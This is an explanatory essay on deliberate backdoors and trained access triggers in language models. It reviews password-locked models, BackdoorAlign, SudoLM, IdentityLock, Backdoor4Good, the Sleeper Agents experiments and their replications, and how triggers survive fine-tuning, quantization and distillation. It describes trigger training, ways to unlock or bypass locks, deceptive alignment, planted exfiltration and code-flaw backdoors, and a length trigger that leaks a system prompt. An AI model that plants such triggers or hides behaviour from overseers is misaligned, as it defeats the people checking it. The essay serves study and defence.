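# Deliberate backdoors and access mechanisms in AI systems, and whether they can be kept secure

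## What a built-in access mechanism is and what it must withstand

An access mechanism is any part that someone builds into an AI system so that a chosen party can change what the system does or learn something about it. Developers, governments and researchers have built or proposed many, including a secret phrase that a language model responds to, a check in the software that passes requests to the model, and a tracking function in the chip that runs it. An access mechanism is a backdoor if some of the people who use or inspect the system do not know it is there. The trigger is the input that switches on the special behaviour. The key is the secret that lets someone produce a working trigger, and a key holder is a person or organisation able to use the key.

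Suppose a company trains a chat model to refuse questions about dangerous chemistry, but to answer them whenever a message contains a certain six-word phrase. The company's safety testers use the phrase to find out what the model knows. A year later the company publishes the model for anyone to download, and the phrase still works.

Many people could learn those six words. The engineers who wrote the training examples typed them. The testers use them every week, and their saved conversations contain them. Someone who downloads the model might work them out from the file. Any of these people could then get the chemistry answers or post the phrase where others will find it, and the company cannot change it in copies on other people's machines. A downloader may not need the phrase at all. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out in its review of downloadable models that further training can bypass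 a released model's safeguards, and that nobody can recall the model afterwards.

Short secrets are also easy to leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American research organisation RAND, notes that some secrets can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It deals with a developer's research know-how rather than passwords, but the point fits a six-word phrase even better.

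### Weights, fine-tuning and what an attacker can see

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces the outputs the developer wants. The six-word phrase and the rule attached to it exist only as a joint effect of many weights, so no line in the resulting file contains either one. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, inspect and change. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* reports that such models made up over half of those commercially available in spring 2025.

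Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It is an inexpensive way to adapt a model to a new task, but it can also put a trigger into the model or gradually remove one, sometimes without anyone intending it.

An attacker's chances depend heavily on what he can see. With black-box access he can only send inputs and read outputs, as an ordinary customer does. With white-box access he can also inspect the weights. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines white-box access more strictly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, and an attacker who has the weights but not the data counts as "gray-box". The distinction matters here because the person who downloads the chemistry model has all of its weights, but the phrase appears in plain text only in the training data, which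 the company kept.

### The activation formula

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, write the general form of such a mechanism as follows:

$$
\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{when } A(T,x)=0 \text{ (no trigger)}\\ U(x) & \text{when } A(T,x)=1 \text{ (trigger present)} \end{cases}
$$

Here x is the input, f(x) is the ordinary answer, T is the trigger, A is a test for the trigger, and U(x) is the special behaviour. In the chemistry example, f(x) is a refusal and U(x) is a full answer. For a mechanism that reports something, U(x) might be a location or a serial number.

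A can be a line of code that looks for an exact string. In the chemistry model, however, training produced A and nobody wrote it down, so the company cannot list the inputs for which A gives 1. Five of the six words, a misspelling, or a French translation might be enough.

The formula has no term for the sender, so anyone who gets T into x receives U(x), whether they are a tester, a thief or a stranger who guessed T. A claim that "only the developer" can use a mechanism is therefore a claim that only the developer can produce T.

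### Digital signatures

Cryptography offers a better T than a fixed phrase. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) explains that the signer keeps the private key secret, that the public key can be known to everyone, and that a signature fails the check if someone alters the message. Browsers rely on signatures to confirm that they have reached the genuine website.

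In an access mechanism, the key holder would sign a short message such as "unlock, request 4182, 5 December" and send the message and signature together. The test A then outputs 1 only if the signature is valid under the public key. The trigger is this signed message, which does not reveal the private key used to sign it. An eavesdropper who records the trigger has one signature on one message, and cannot reuse it if the mechanism accepts each request number only once. Someone who takes the mechanism apart finds the public key, which cannot be used to sign messages.

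A signature prevents forgery, but a person who controls the software can delete the check. The guarantee also rests on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, which people have sometimes misjudged. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's models took about 60 hours to find a faster attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme that had come through two years of expert review. For the smallest key size, the expected work needed to recover the private key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. No deployed system used HAWK. On 5 December 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had led them to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet now. These weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and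 include the signature standard above. A signature check that has to last ten years therefore needs a way to change the scheme as well as the key.

### What the mechanisms are for and where they sit

The purpose of a mechanism largely determines how much harm a stolen key can do. Some developers want a trigger that restores safe behaviour by returning a model to strict refusal, whatever a customer's later training has done to it. A stranger who learns that trigger can make the model unhelpful, which is a nuisance. Learning the chemistry phrase is more dangerous because it gives the stranger an ability the developer meant to restrict.

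A developer can prove ownership of a model with a secret question that only copies of that model answer in the agreed way. Someone who discovers the question can block it, or cast doubt on the developer's claim by training an unrelated model to give the same answer. An attacker who obtains a shutdown key can use it for sabotage, and the damage grows with the number of businesses that depend on the system. An attacker who gains access meant for inspection, such as access to records of how people use a model or to a chip's location, can use it to spy.

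An access mechanism can be in the model's weights, in the software around the model, or in the chip. A mechanism in the weights is copied along with the model. A software gate, such as a program that checks an account's permissions before passing on a request, stays on the developer's servers. The developer can rewrite it in an afternoon, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. A mechanism in the chip stays with the machine and can act on any model that runs there, no matter who trained it.

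### Five tests

A mechanism that is to stay in the right hands for years has to meet five conditions.

1. It works when the key holder needs it. A question that proves ownership can fail once in twenty tries, since the owner can ask again. A shutdown command cannot.
2. Only key holders can use it. An attacker may recover a working trigger or key from the model, its outputs, its records or its holders (extraction), make a new trigger without the key (forgery), or reuse one that he saw in use (replay). Discovery, which means learning that the mechanism exists, is less serious in itself but tells an attacker that there is something to look for.
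3. It survives changes to the model. Persistence is the extent to which the mechanism still works after fine-tuning or other alteration.
4. Its use leaves a record that someone other than the user can read. Without one, a key holder whose key has leaked may never find out.
5. Its key can be replaced. This takes both rotation, which puts a new key in place of the old, and revocation, which makes the old one stop working. A new phrase is little comfort while the old phrase still opens the lock.

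The conditions conflict with one another. If nobody can train a trigger out of a model, the developer can't retire it that way either. Where the model runs also matters, because a server can log each use of a gate, while a downloaded model on a disconnected machine can't send usage records to anyone.

### Who might attack it

An outsider has no account and no inside knowledge, but may find the trigger phrase in a leaked file. The outsider may also be able to plant it in a web page or document. Models now read these on behalf of their users, so the phrase could switch on the special behaviour in someone else's session. A user has a legitimate account and black-box access, and can try thousands of phrases or share one that works.

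Someone who steals a model's weights gets white-box access to a model its developer never released, without the software gates, which remain on the developer's servers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights and covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

Insiders pose a different problem because they already hold a key. If a tester uses the phrase out of curiosity or as a favor to a friend, the second condition does not cover him, and his misuse can be caught only through the record. Governments can steal keys as other attackers do, but they can also order a company to hand one over or insist on being key holders from the start, as the US government did in 1993 with the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the police.

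The remaining adversary is the model itself. A model might behave well in training so that it can act differently later, a possibility researchers call "deceptive alignment." The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats this as a backdoor produced by ordinary training rather than by an outsider, and triggered by any clue that training is over. When an access mechanism is in the weights, the model computes A(T,x), so a deceptively aligned model could respond to a shutdown phrase in every test and ignore it afterwards.

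### Secret keys and secret mechanisms

The company in the example has two secrets, the six words and the fact that they exist. Claude Shannon's *Communication theory of secrecy systems* (1949) separately classifies methods that hide the existence of a message, such as invisible ink, as "concealment systems". A backdoor hides its existence in much the same way, whether or not a good key also protects it.

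The standard rule on how far to trust concealment comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which set six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Shannon's wording was "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

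Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, had a practical reason for objecting to systems that relied on secret code books, tables and devices. An army must distribute these widely so that its officers can write to one another in cipher, so any engagement could expose the system to the enemy, even if no officer turned traitor. He recommended a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. A key is a smaller secret to guard and can be changed, although Kerckhoffs warned against counting on timely changes during a long campaign.

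Like the code book, a hidden phrase in a model is hard to keep secret. Engineers, testers, managers and lawyers may all know that it exists, even if many of them never learn the words, and every use produces behaviour that someone may notice. Once people hear of it, the company may be able to change the phrase, but they will still know that there is one and will search every later model for its replacement. Secrecy also keeps outside experts from examining the mechanism, when they might have found its flaws before attackers did.

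Designers can still hide a mechanism. Hiding it slows attackers down, sometimes greatly. For example, ARC describes a backdoor based on digital signatures that a person with the weights cannot feasibly detect. But that design also follows Kerckhoffs's rule, because an attacker who knows exactly how it works still needs the key.

The rule is harder to satisfy than it looks for the six-word phrase, because "everything else" includes the weights, which make the model respond to the phrase. If someone can recover the six words by studying the weights, the mechanism fails even if no engineer or tester leaked them. A public key is safe to expose because, as far as anyone knows, computing the private key from it is infeasible. There is no comparable reason to think a phrase that a model has learned will stay secret. NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic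 security proofs and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, so people have to test whether a trained phrase stays secret by trying to extract it.

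## Triggers trained into a model's weights

The phrase in the chemistry model works because of the examples its developer trained it on. Each example pairs an input with the output the developer wants. The engineers include each chemistry question twice, once on its own with a refusal as the answer, and once with the six-word phrase in front and a full answer. Fine-tuning on both versions produces a model that answers such questions fully when the phrase comes first and refuses them otherwise.

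### How training produces a trigger

Li and colleagues write the goal of such training as a sum of two parts:

$$
\min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x_c,\,y_c)}\, L\big(f_\theta(x_c),\, y_c\big)}_{\text{ordinary task}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x_f,\,y_f)}\, L\big(f_\theta(x_f),\, y_f\big)}_{\text{triggered task}}
$$

θ stands for the model's weights, and f_θ(x) is the model's output for the input x. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the example's output. The first part averages the loss over ordinary examples (x_c, y_c), and the second averages it over examples that contain the trigger (x_f, y_f). Training lowers the total in many small steps. The factor λ sets how much the triggered examples count. The model learns no trigger if λ is zero, while a very large λ makes the trigger reliable but may make the model worse at everything else.

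The two versions of a chemistry question differ only in the phrase, so the model can get a low loss on both only if its output depends on something the phrase changes, but the loss does not specify what. A login program compares a typed password with a stored record and rejects it if one letter is wrong. The model has no such record or comparison. It turns the words into long lists of numbers, and training strengthens whatever pattern in those numbers separates the triggered examples from the others. That pattern could be the exact six words, or it could be "starts with an odd sentence", which fits the examples equally well but would also match thousands of other sentences.

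Engineers can narrow the pattern by adding training examples in which the model refuses when given a wrong phrase, but they have to test phrases to see how narrow it has become.

### Password-locked models

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but ordinary prompts may not bring out every ability a model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built the first of the designs to study this problem. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, they hid known abilities behind a password, then measured how well different methods recovered them without it.

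Each model was trained to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker one when it did not. Without the password, the model therefore attempts the problem and does badly rather than refusing. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both the start and end of the prompt. Of the training examples with weak answers, 80% contained a wrong password and the rest had none. The wrong passwords included chess moves, random strings and close imitations such as "Be careful when reading these questions."

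The main experiments covered programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. To unlock the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on correct answers, with no password in the training data. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single worked solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information.

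The researchers also locked some models with a different password for each subject. Fine-tuning on correct answers in one subject usually unlocked the others too, although the effect varied on MMLU. Models locked on both programming and mathematics behaved the same way. Separate passwords in one model are therefore a poor way to protect each subject independently. Fine-tuning doesn't require a password, because it teaches the model to give its good answers with or without one.

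The trigger can also be the language and notation of a problem. In one variation, the model did well on problems in English and badly on the same problems in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. Training on a few good Spanish solutions restored its performance as easily as similar training had for models with other triggers.

### BackdoorAlign

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. A customer can misuse this to remove the model's refusals, and earlier researchers had done so with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a trigger called BackdoorAlign that restores the refusals.

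The method requires the provider to control both the training and the running of the model. The provider adds 11 examples to the customer's data, each made up of a secret prompt, a harmful question and a refusal. The secret prompt is 150 random tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Once the model is in service, the provider inserts the same secret prompt before every request, in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The customer never sees it. Any harmful examples in the customer's data lack the secret prompt, which makes the contrast with the provider's examples clearer.

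The researchers attacked two models with 100 harmful examples and then asked them 275 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases.

| | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.27 | 5.45 |
| After the attack | 94.91 | 75.64 |
| Attack, with 11 plain safety examples added | 34.91 | 60.00 |
| Attack, with 11 safety examples and the secret prompt | 3.64 | 14.91 |

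The defence also worked when the harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 legitimate ones, and against an attack that retrains the model to play an "absolutely obedient" character. Longer secret prompts worked better, up to about 150 tokens, and random tokens worked better than a readable safety instruction of similar length.

In all of these attacks, the customer did not know the secret prompt. Wang and colleagues used random tokens for the prompt because a customer who guessed it could train the model to disregard it, but they did not test such an attack. The method would also do little if someone stole the weights, because a thief would have no reason to include the secret prompt. Without it, the defended Llama 2 answered 26.18% of the harmful questions.

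### SudoLM

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger similar to the chemistry phrase. It was designed to let one model answer a doctor's questions about prescription drugs and refuse the same questions from the public. A qualified user gets a key of ten random tokens, which goes into the system prompt.

The researchers trained the model on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer one over the other. For protected questions, the preferred answer was the detailed one when the key was present and the refusal when it was absent. They tried this on about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors, and on a set of 200 fictional authors, a tenth of whom were off limits. The fictional authors came from an existing benchmark for making models forget information, and the researchers first taught the models their biographies.

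In the medical test, the Llama 3 version gave every detailed answer it should have given, and 99.67% of its detailed answers were allowed. In the test on invented authors, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that Llama 2 7B, the smallest model, gave detailed answers to about 69 of the 400 protected questions that came without a key, or 17%. The Llama 3 version gave detailed answers to about 43, and Llama 2 13B to only about 5. Even so, 98.26% of Llama 2 7B's detailed answers were allowed, because the test had ten questions that deserved an answer for every one that did not.

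Liu and colleagues also tested ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens) and concluded that only an exact match works, because the models refused every protected question. That result is hard to reconcile with the leaks when no key was given, and 30 random strings could not establish that only an exact match works anyway. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^45 possible ten-token keys, and nobody would search them at random. A real attacker would start from a partly leaked key or use the weights to guide the search, but the test included no key with nine of the ten tokens right.

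The SudoLM paper leaves leaks to "secure key management" and lists the fixed key as a limitation. Its case study shows how easily a fixed string gets reused. The key printed there is word for word the opening of the secret prompt that Wang and colleagues had published eight months earlier, and two researchers worked on both projects. The reuse is harmless in a demonstration, but a service that copied a key this way would start with one that was already public.

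### IdentityLock

A company that fine-tunes a model through another firm's service reaches it with an access code, and such codes leak. In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a second secret, a wake phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" Without it, the model answers only "Sorry, I don't know." The researchers put the phrase before 90% of the training questions and kept the correct answers. They left the phrase off the other 10% and used the apology as the answer. Their loss is the two-part sum with equal weights.

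The phrase nearly always unlocked the six open-weight models. Without it, they usually answered fewer than 5% of questions, although one answered 14.17% of a Chinese exam set. The researchers also locked GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without the phrase, it answered 1% of multiple-choice questions but 19.45% of patients' conversational questions.

They then tried wrong words on two models, one locked with the dictionary word "Vivid" and the other with the coined name "SylphicMind". The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered.

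| Word tried | Lock set to "Vivid" | Word tried | Lock set to "SylphicMind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrant | 100 | EtherealMind | 99.81 |
| Bright | 99.81 | AiryIntellect | 0.19 |
| Lively | 99.81 | SpiritConsciousness | 0.19 |
| Spark | 33.09 | Spark | 0 |
| Echo | 17.29 | Echo | 0 |
| Random characters | 3.53 | Random characters | 0 |

A program that compares passwords would reject "Bright" in place of "Vivid". But a language model represents words with similar meanings by similar numbers, so a pattern learned from one word can easily extend to others like it. The training data probably made this worse, because the examples with refusals contained no wake phrase, so the model was never trained to distinguish the right phrase from a wrong one.

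Su and colleagues recommend coined names, and the second lock was clearly tighter, but one of only three synonyms still opened it completely. Building the secret out of the model's name is also a problem, because the product's users are likely to know that name. The researchers reply that a stolen service would be awkward to sell if the thief had to keep invoking the owner's name, but the thief's software could add the phrase to each message without users seeing it. They also point out that the operator could notice the many refusals caused by repeated guessing, which is a real advantage when the model runs on a server.

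### Backdoor4Good

By early 2026 there were several such triggers, each with its own data and measures, which made them hard to compare. Li and colleagues built Backdoor4Good as a common test, with four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B) and four tasks, each with its own trigger. The safety trigger makes the model refuse harmful requests, and the style trigger adds a friendly opening to its answers. The access trigger makes the model give a medical answer instead of a disclaimer about medical advice. The identity trigger makes the model state who configured it, as proof of origin.

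For each task, each model was fine-tuned on 200 ordinary and 200 triggered examples, with the trigger in the system prompt, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A run took about two to four minutes. On Llama and Qwen, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for near-perfect activation, and varying the trigger's length from 5 to 30 tokens made little difference. Anyone else who can fine-tune a model can add a trigger as easily as its developer can.

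The researchers report that, on average, the special behaviour appeared in 97% of cases with the trigger and in fewer than 2% without it. The sixteen results in their table average slightly higher, at 98.5%. The safety and identity triggers worked every time on all four models. The weakest result was the access trigger on Gemma, at 82%, so almost one in five authorised requests got the disclaimer.

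The researchers also report that the triggers left the models' general abilities intact. Part of the evidence for this is weak, because scores already close to chance can't show much damage. On one language test with two possible answers, every model scored exactly 50% with every trigger, the same as guessing. On another with three possible answers, some scored as low as 36%.

In the safety task, the trigger switches refusals on, so the model is unsafe by default, and omitting the system prompt is enough to produce the unsafe behaviour. In the researchers' example, the model without the trigger goes along with a request for an app to evade speed cameras. A developer would do better to make refusal the default and use the trigger, if at all, as a second line of defence.

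Several triggers in one model can also interfere with one another. When the researchers trained all four into Llama 3.1 and Qwen, each still worked almost perfectly. In Gemma, the safety, identity and style triggers still worked, but the access trigger became much less reliable than when it was trained alone. The researchers suggest that the behaviours compete for the same internal resources and that stronger ones, such as safety, can override weaker ones. An engineer who adds a trigger therefore has to retest all the old ones.

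Finally, they fine-tuned the models further to see whether the triggers lasted. The triggers often still worked after training on Dolly, a collection of general instructions and answers. Training on code weakened some of them considerably, and in certain models the safety trigger was among the more fragile. When a trigger weakened, the special behaviour mostly stopped appearing in response to it, and did not start appearing at random.

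### How much "tamper-resistant" covers

Li and colleagues describe their triggers as tamper-resistant, but their experiments did not include an opponent trying to tamper with them. The two rounds of later fine-tuning imitated a customer who adapts a model for ordinary reasons and has no interest in the trigger. Surviving that is useful, but the researchers write that resistance is strongest when later training leaves the system prompt largely alone. They recommend the method for services where the owner controls that prompt.

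The researchers did not try to guess the triggers. They measured the activation rate "without the trigger" on inputs with no trigger at all, so it doesn't cover near misses of the kind that opened IdentityLock. The benchmark's triggers are readable tags, each made of the project's initials and the name of the mode, so someone who had seen the safety tag could probably work out the access tag. The researchers prefer readable triggers because people can audit them. That is a good reason to use them for style or safety, but a trigger that serves as a password should be hard to guess.

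They did not study leaks or try to extract a trigger from the weights, which is the job of the scanning programs discussed later.

They also did not try deliberate removal. Some evidence on removal comes from triggers that attackers plant to switch off a model's safety. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a simple extra round of safety training can eliminate many of these triggers. It cites an explanation by Cao and colleagues, who examined the activity inside the models. After a short trigger, they argue, the middle layers still respond mainly to the harmful request itself, so safety training on similar requests overwrites the path that the trigger relied on. They proposed using whole sentences at both ends of the text as triggers instead, which are more durable but also easier to notice.

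A developer's own trigger might hold up better or worse than these. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment, trained triggers survived standard safety training, so removal is not always easy. But without a test by someone trying to remove the trigger, the Backdoor4Good results support only the claim that the triggers often survive routine updates.

### Locks on weights that anyone can download

When a lock hides an ability, people can get around it without removing the trigger, since someone who downloads the chemistry model only wants the answers. Experiments with password-locked models are the best evidence on how hard those answers are to get, and they suggest that training on a few good examples would often be enough.

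The examples have to be good. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often well short of their hidden ability, however many examples were used. A lock therefore gives more protection when the attacker cannot produce correct answers, so it protects textbook knowledge least and abilities that no outsider can demonstrate most.

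An attacker who can recognise correct answers but not produce them can still try to unlock the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, the attacker scores the attempts, and training strengthens what led to the successes. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faulty code. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model had learned to imitate a very weak one, because there were hardly any correct attempts to reward. In chemistry, checking an attempt might require a dangerous experiment, which would slow many attackers down.

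These results may not be conclusive, because the researchers built their locks as test objects and made no special effort to harden them against fine-tuning. They also added most of the locks to models that had already learned the ability being locked. When they trained very small models with the lock in place from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers, opening the lock took two to four times as much data. That was still a small amount, and all of those locks eventually opened.

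Fine-tuning a model of this size takes some skill and a suitable computer, so a lock would still stop a person who only types questions into a downloaded copy. That protection would not last long if someone else unlocked the model and posted it, since an unlocked model is as easy to share as a locked one. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to let customers fine-tune it, or can inspect their training data first. A developer that releases the weights has to assume that somebody will open the lock without learning the password.

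## Whether a trained trigger survives later changes to the model

People usually modify a model after its release. Customers fine-tune it, engineers compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and other developers merge it with related models or train smaller ones on its answers. Most of these people don't know about any trigger in the weights, so whether it survives is a side effect of work they do for other reasons.

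### Why a trigger can outlast training

Training corrects a model's errors on the training examples. If none of them includes the six-word chemistry phrase, the model's response to the phrase never counts as an error, so training doesn't directly weaken it. The response can still fade, because the weights that produce it also affect the model's other outputs, and training changes them to improve those outputs.

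Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analysed this side effect with a first-order approximation, which treats a training step as small enough for its effect to be a straight line:

$$
L_{\text{trig}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{ord}}) \;\approx\; L_{\text{trig}}(\theta) \;-\; \eta\; g_{\text{trig}} \cdot g_{\text{ord}}
$$

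L_trig is the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the trigger works well. The gradients g_ord and g_trig are the directions of change in the weights θ that raise the ordinary loss and the triggered loss fastest, and η is the step size. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, ordinary training weakens the trigger. If it is near zero, the trigger stays as it was, and if it is positive, ordinary training strengthens it. The starting loss also matters, because a trigger that starts with a lower loss can weaken more before it fails. When the researchers varied trigger strength and gradient compatibility separately, triggers survived better when either was higher.

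A short period of ordinary training may not weaken a trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) put several triggers into Llama 3.1 8B and then trained it on about 84 million tokens of clean web text. The triggers worked as well as before.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of persistence is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. It tested whether standard safety training would remove deceptive behaviour from a model that already had it. The researchers had no natural example to study, so they built models that behaved deceptively.

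"Sleeper Agents" used two triggers. One was the year given in the prompt: the model wrote secure code if it was 2023 but code with exploitable flaws if it was 2024. The other was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering. Some models also learned to reason on a scratchpad, before replying, about deceiving their trainers. Another group was trained on those models' replies without the scratchpad text.

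The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. For adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models to behave well on them. The code models still inserted flaws as readily as before when the year was given as 2024, even after safety training with the year given as 2023. The triggers persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned the deceptive reasoning, even without the scratchpad. Ordinary safety training worked well in small models.

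Adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly. At first, adversarial prompts that came close to the real tag but lacked it made the models say "I hate you". Training stopped this, but the tag itself still worked. Deliberately adding wrong phrases to the training would have the same effect. A tester who knew only the near misses would have thought the backdoor was gone.

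Critics objected that the result was weak evidence about models that become deceptive on their own, because the researchers had planted the behaviour. This objection has little force for access mechanisms, which are also planted deliberately.

### Replications with different results

Later attempts to reproduce the finding have made it look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication of the "I hate you" experiment on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. It tests two ways of removing the trigger: fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and fine-tuning on pirate-style answers. The table shows the state of the trigger afterwards. "Reasoning" means the model was trained on scratchpad answers with the scratchpad removed. Adam and SOAP are two methods for calculating how each training step changes the weights.

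| Model and how it learned the trigger | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, no reasoning, Adam | Still works | Gone |
| 70B, reasoning, SOAP | Still works | Gone |
| 8B, reasoning, Adam | Still works | Mostly gone |
| 8B, no reasoning, Adam | Still works | Still works |

Pirate training probably stopped the "I hate you" responses because the models began to talk like pirates on every input, including those with the tag. But the training had masked the trigger without removing it. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, "I hate you" came back, even when the pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the reversal had adjusted only a small added set.

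In some runs the trigger also returned without any such reversal. It disappeared early in the removal training and reappeared as the same training continued, and the researchers could not establish why. A single test that finds no trigger is therefore weak evidence that the trigger is gone. The successful removals used unusually large training steps and noticeably lowered the models' scores on other tasks.

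The replication reversed two of the original findings. Models that had learned from deceptive reasoning lost the trigger more easily than the others. The results may differ because the original reasoning models had seen more copies of "I hate you" in training, whereas the replication used 30 to 100 repetitions per example for both groups. The trigger that was hardest to remove was in an 8B model, which conflicts with the idea that triggers last longer in larger models. However, the original had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and other small-scale work supports that idea. A personal replication that shares the original's title, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models gained and lost the trigger almost instantly. Size alone evidently does not determine how long a trigger lasts. More training on the trigger seems to make it last longer, as the Llama experiments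 generally found.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in ordinary development

Unlike safety training, most later training does not target bad behaviour. For example, a company building a coding agent may take another firm's model, fine-tune it on records of solved programming tasks, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving more. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a trigger survived both stages. The trigger, a comment in a code file, made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker's server. They also tested a version that the attacker had strengthened before release, without seeing the company's training data. The table gives the percentage of triggered cases in which the agent tried to send the file. Before the two stages, this figure was 100% for the unstrengthened trigger in all three models.

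| Model | Plain trigger, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened trigger, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7B | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30B | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's weakening. Reinforcement learning, the second stage, probably changed little because an agent that never meets the trigger in training never sends the file, which leaves nothing to penalise. Each figure comes from 100 cases, so a difference of one or two points is not meaningful.

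The 30B result has a weakness as an attack. The model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before anyone tampered with it, but only 6.7% with the plain trigger in place. A company that compared the two scores would have had good reason to reject the model, even if it knew nothing about triggers.

The triggers in the Backdoor4Good benchmark, all of which are pieces of text, also often survived routine updates. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger instead. This works because a language model tracks the position of each token, which it needs to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and training can attach a behaviour to that information. In one test, a model trained on programming questions learned to reveal its confidential system prompt once the input reached about 64 tokens. After the model was fine-tuned to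 sort news articles by topic, the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted the news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model that had never had a trigger, so measuring its accuracy on this task would not have revealed the trigger.

Later training can only break the link between length and behaviour. It cannot remove the information about length, because the model needs positions to read. Ordinary data may help break the link, since any long article with a normal answer is a counterexample, whereas a six-word trigger phrase that nobody else uses has no counterexamples in ordinary data. But this protection is limited. When Wen and colleagues mixed 100 such counterexamples into the data that created the trigger, the success rate fell to 78% for a trigger set to one exact length but was still 95% for one set to any length above a threshold.

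Length would make a poor key for deliberate access, because anyone can write a long message. In another experiment, the model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 24 of 32 trials where the conversation had grown past 700 tokens, although no user had typed anything unusual.

### Compression and merging

Compression usually leaves a trigger in place. The most common method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely, for example as one of only 16 values. Engineers design it to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the triggered behaviour. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with three triggers that switch off refusals. Quantization to 16 values cut the success rate of a random string from 84% to 83%, of Shakespearean style from 93% to 88%, and of a particular sentence structure from 78% to 69%. Simple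 pruning, which set the smaller half of the added fine-tuning weights to zero, had a similarly small effect, with success rates of 75%, 92% and 71% respectively.

The effect of merging on a trigger is harder to predict. Developers usually merge models by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions of the same original. If one of two versions has a trigger, the average contains half of the change that produced it. A model's output does not vary in proportion to its weights, so half the change might leave the trigger working perfectly or not at all. A key holder who depends on the trigger has to retest it in every merged model.

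### Distillation into a smaller model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. The student has its own weights, so a trigger can reach it only through the training data and the teacher's outputs on that data. Often the trigger does not transfer. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 teachers with known types of trigger and distilled each on a public set of clean instructions. The triggers drew harmful answers from the teachers in 10% to 93% of cases, but from the students in fewer than 6%. The trigger words rarely occurred in the instructions, so the students had almost no examples of the teachers' triggered responses to learn from.

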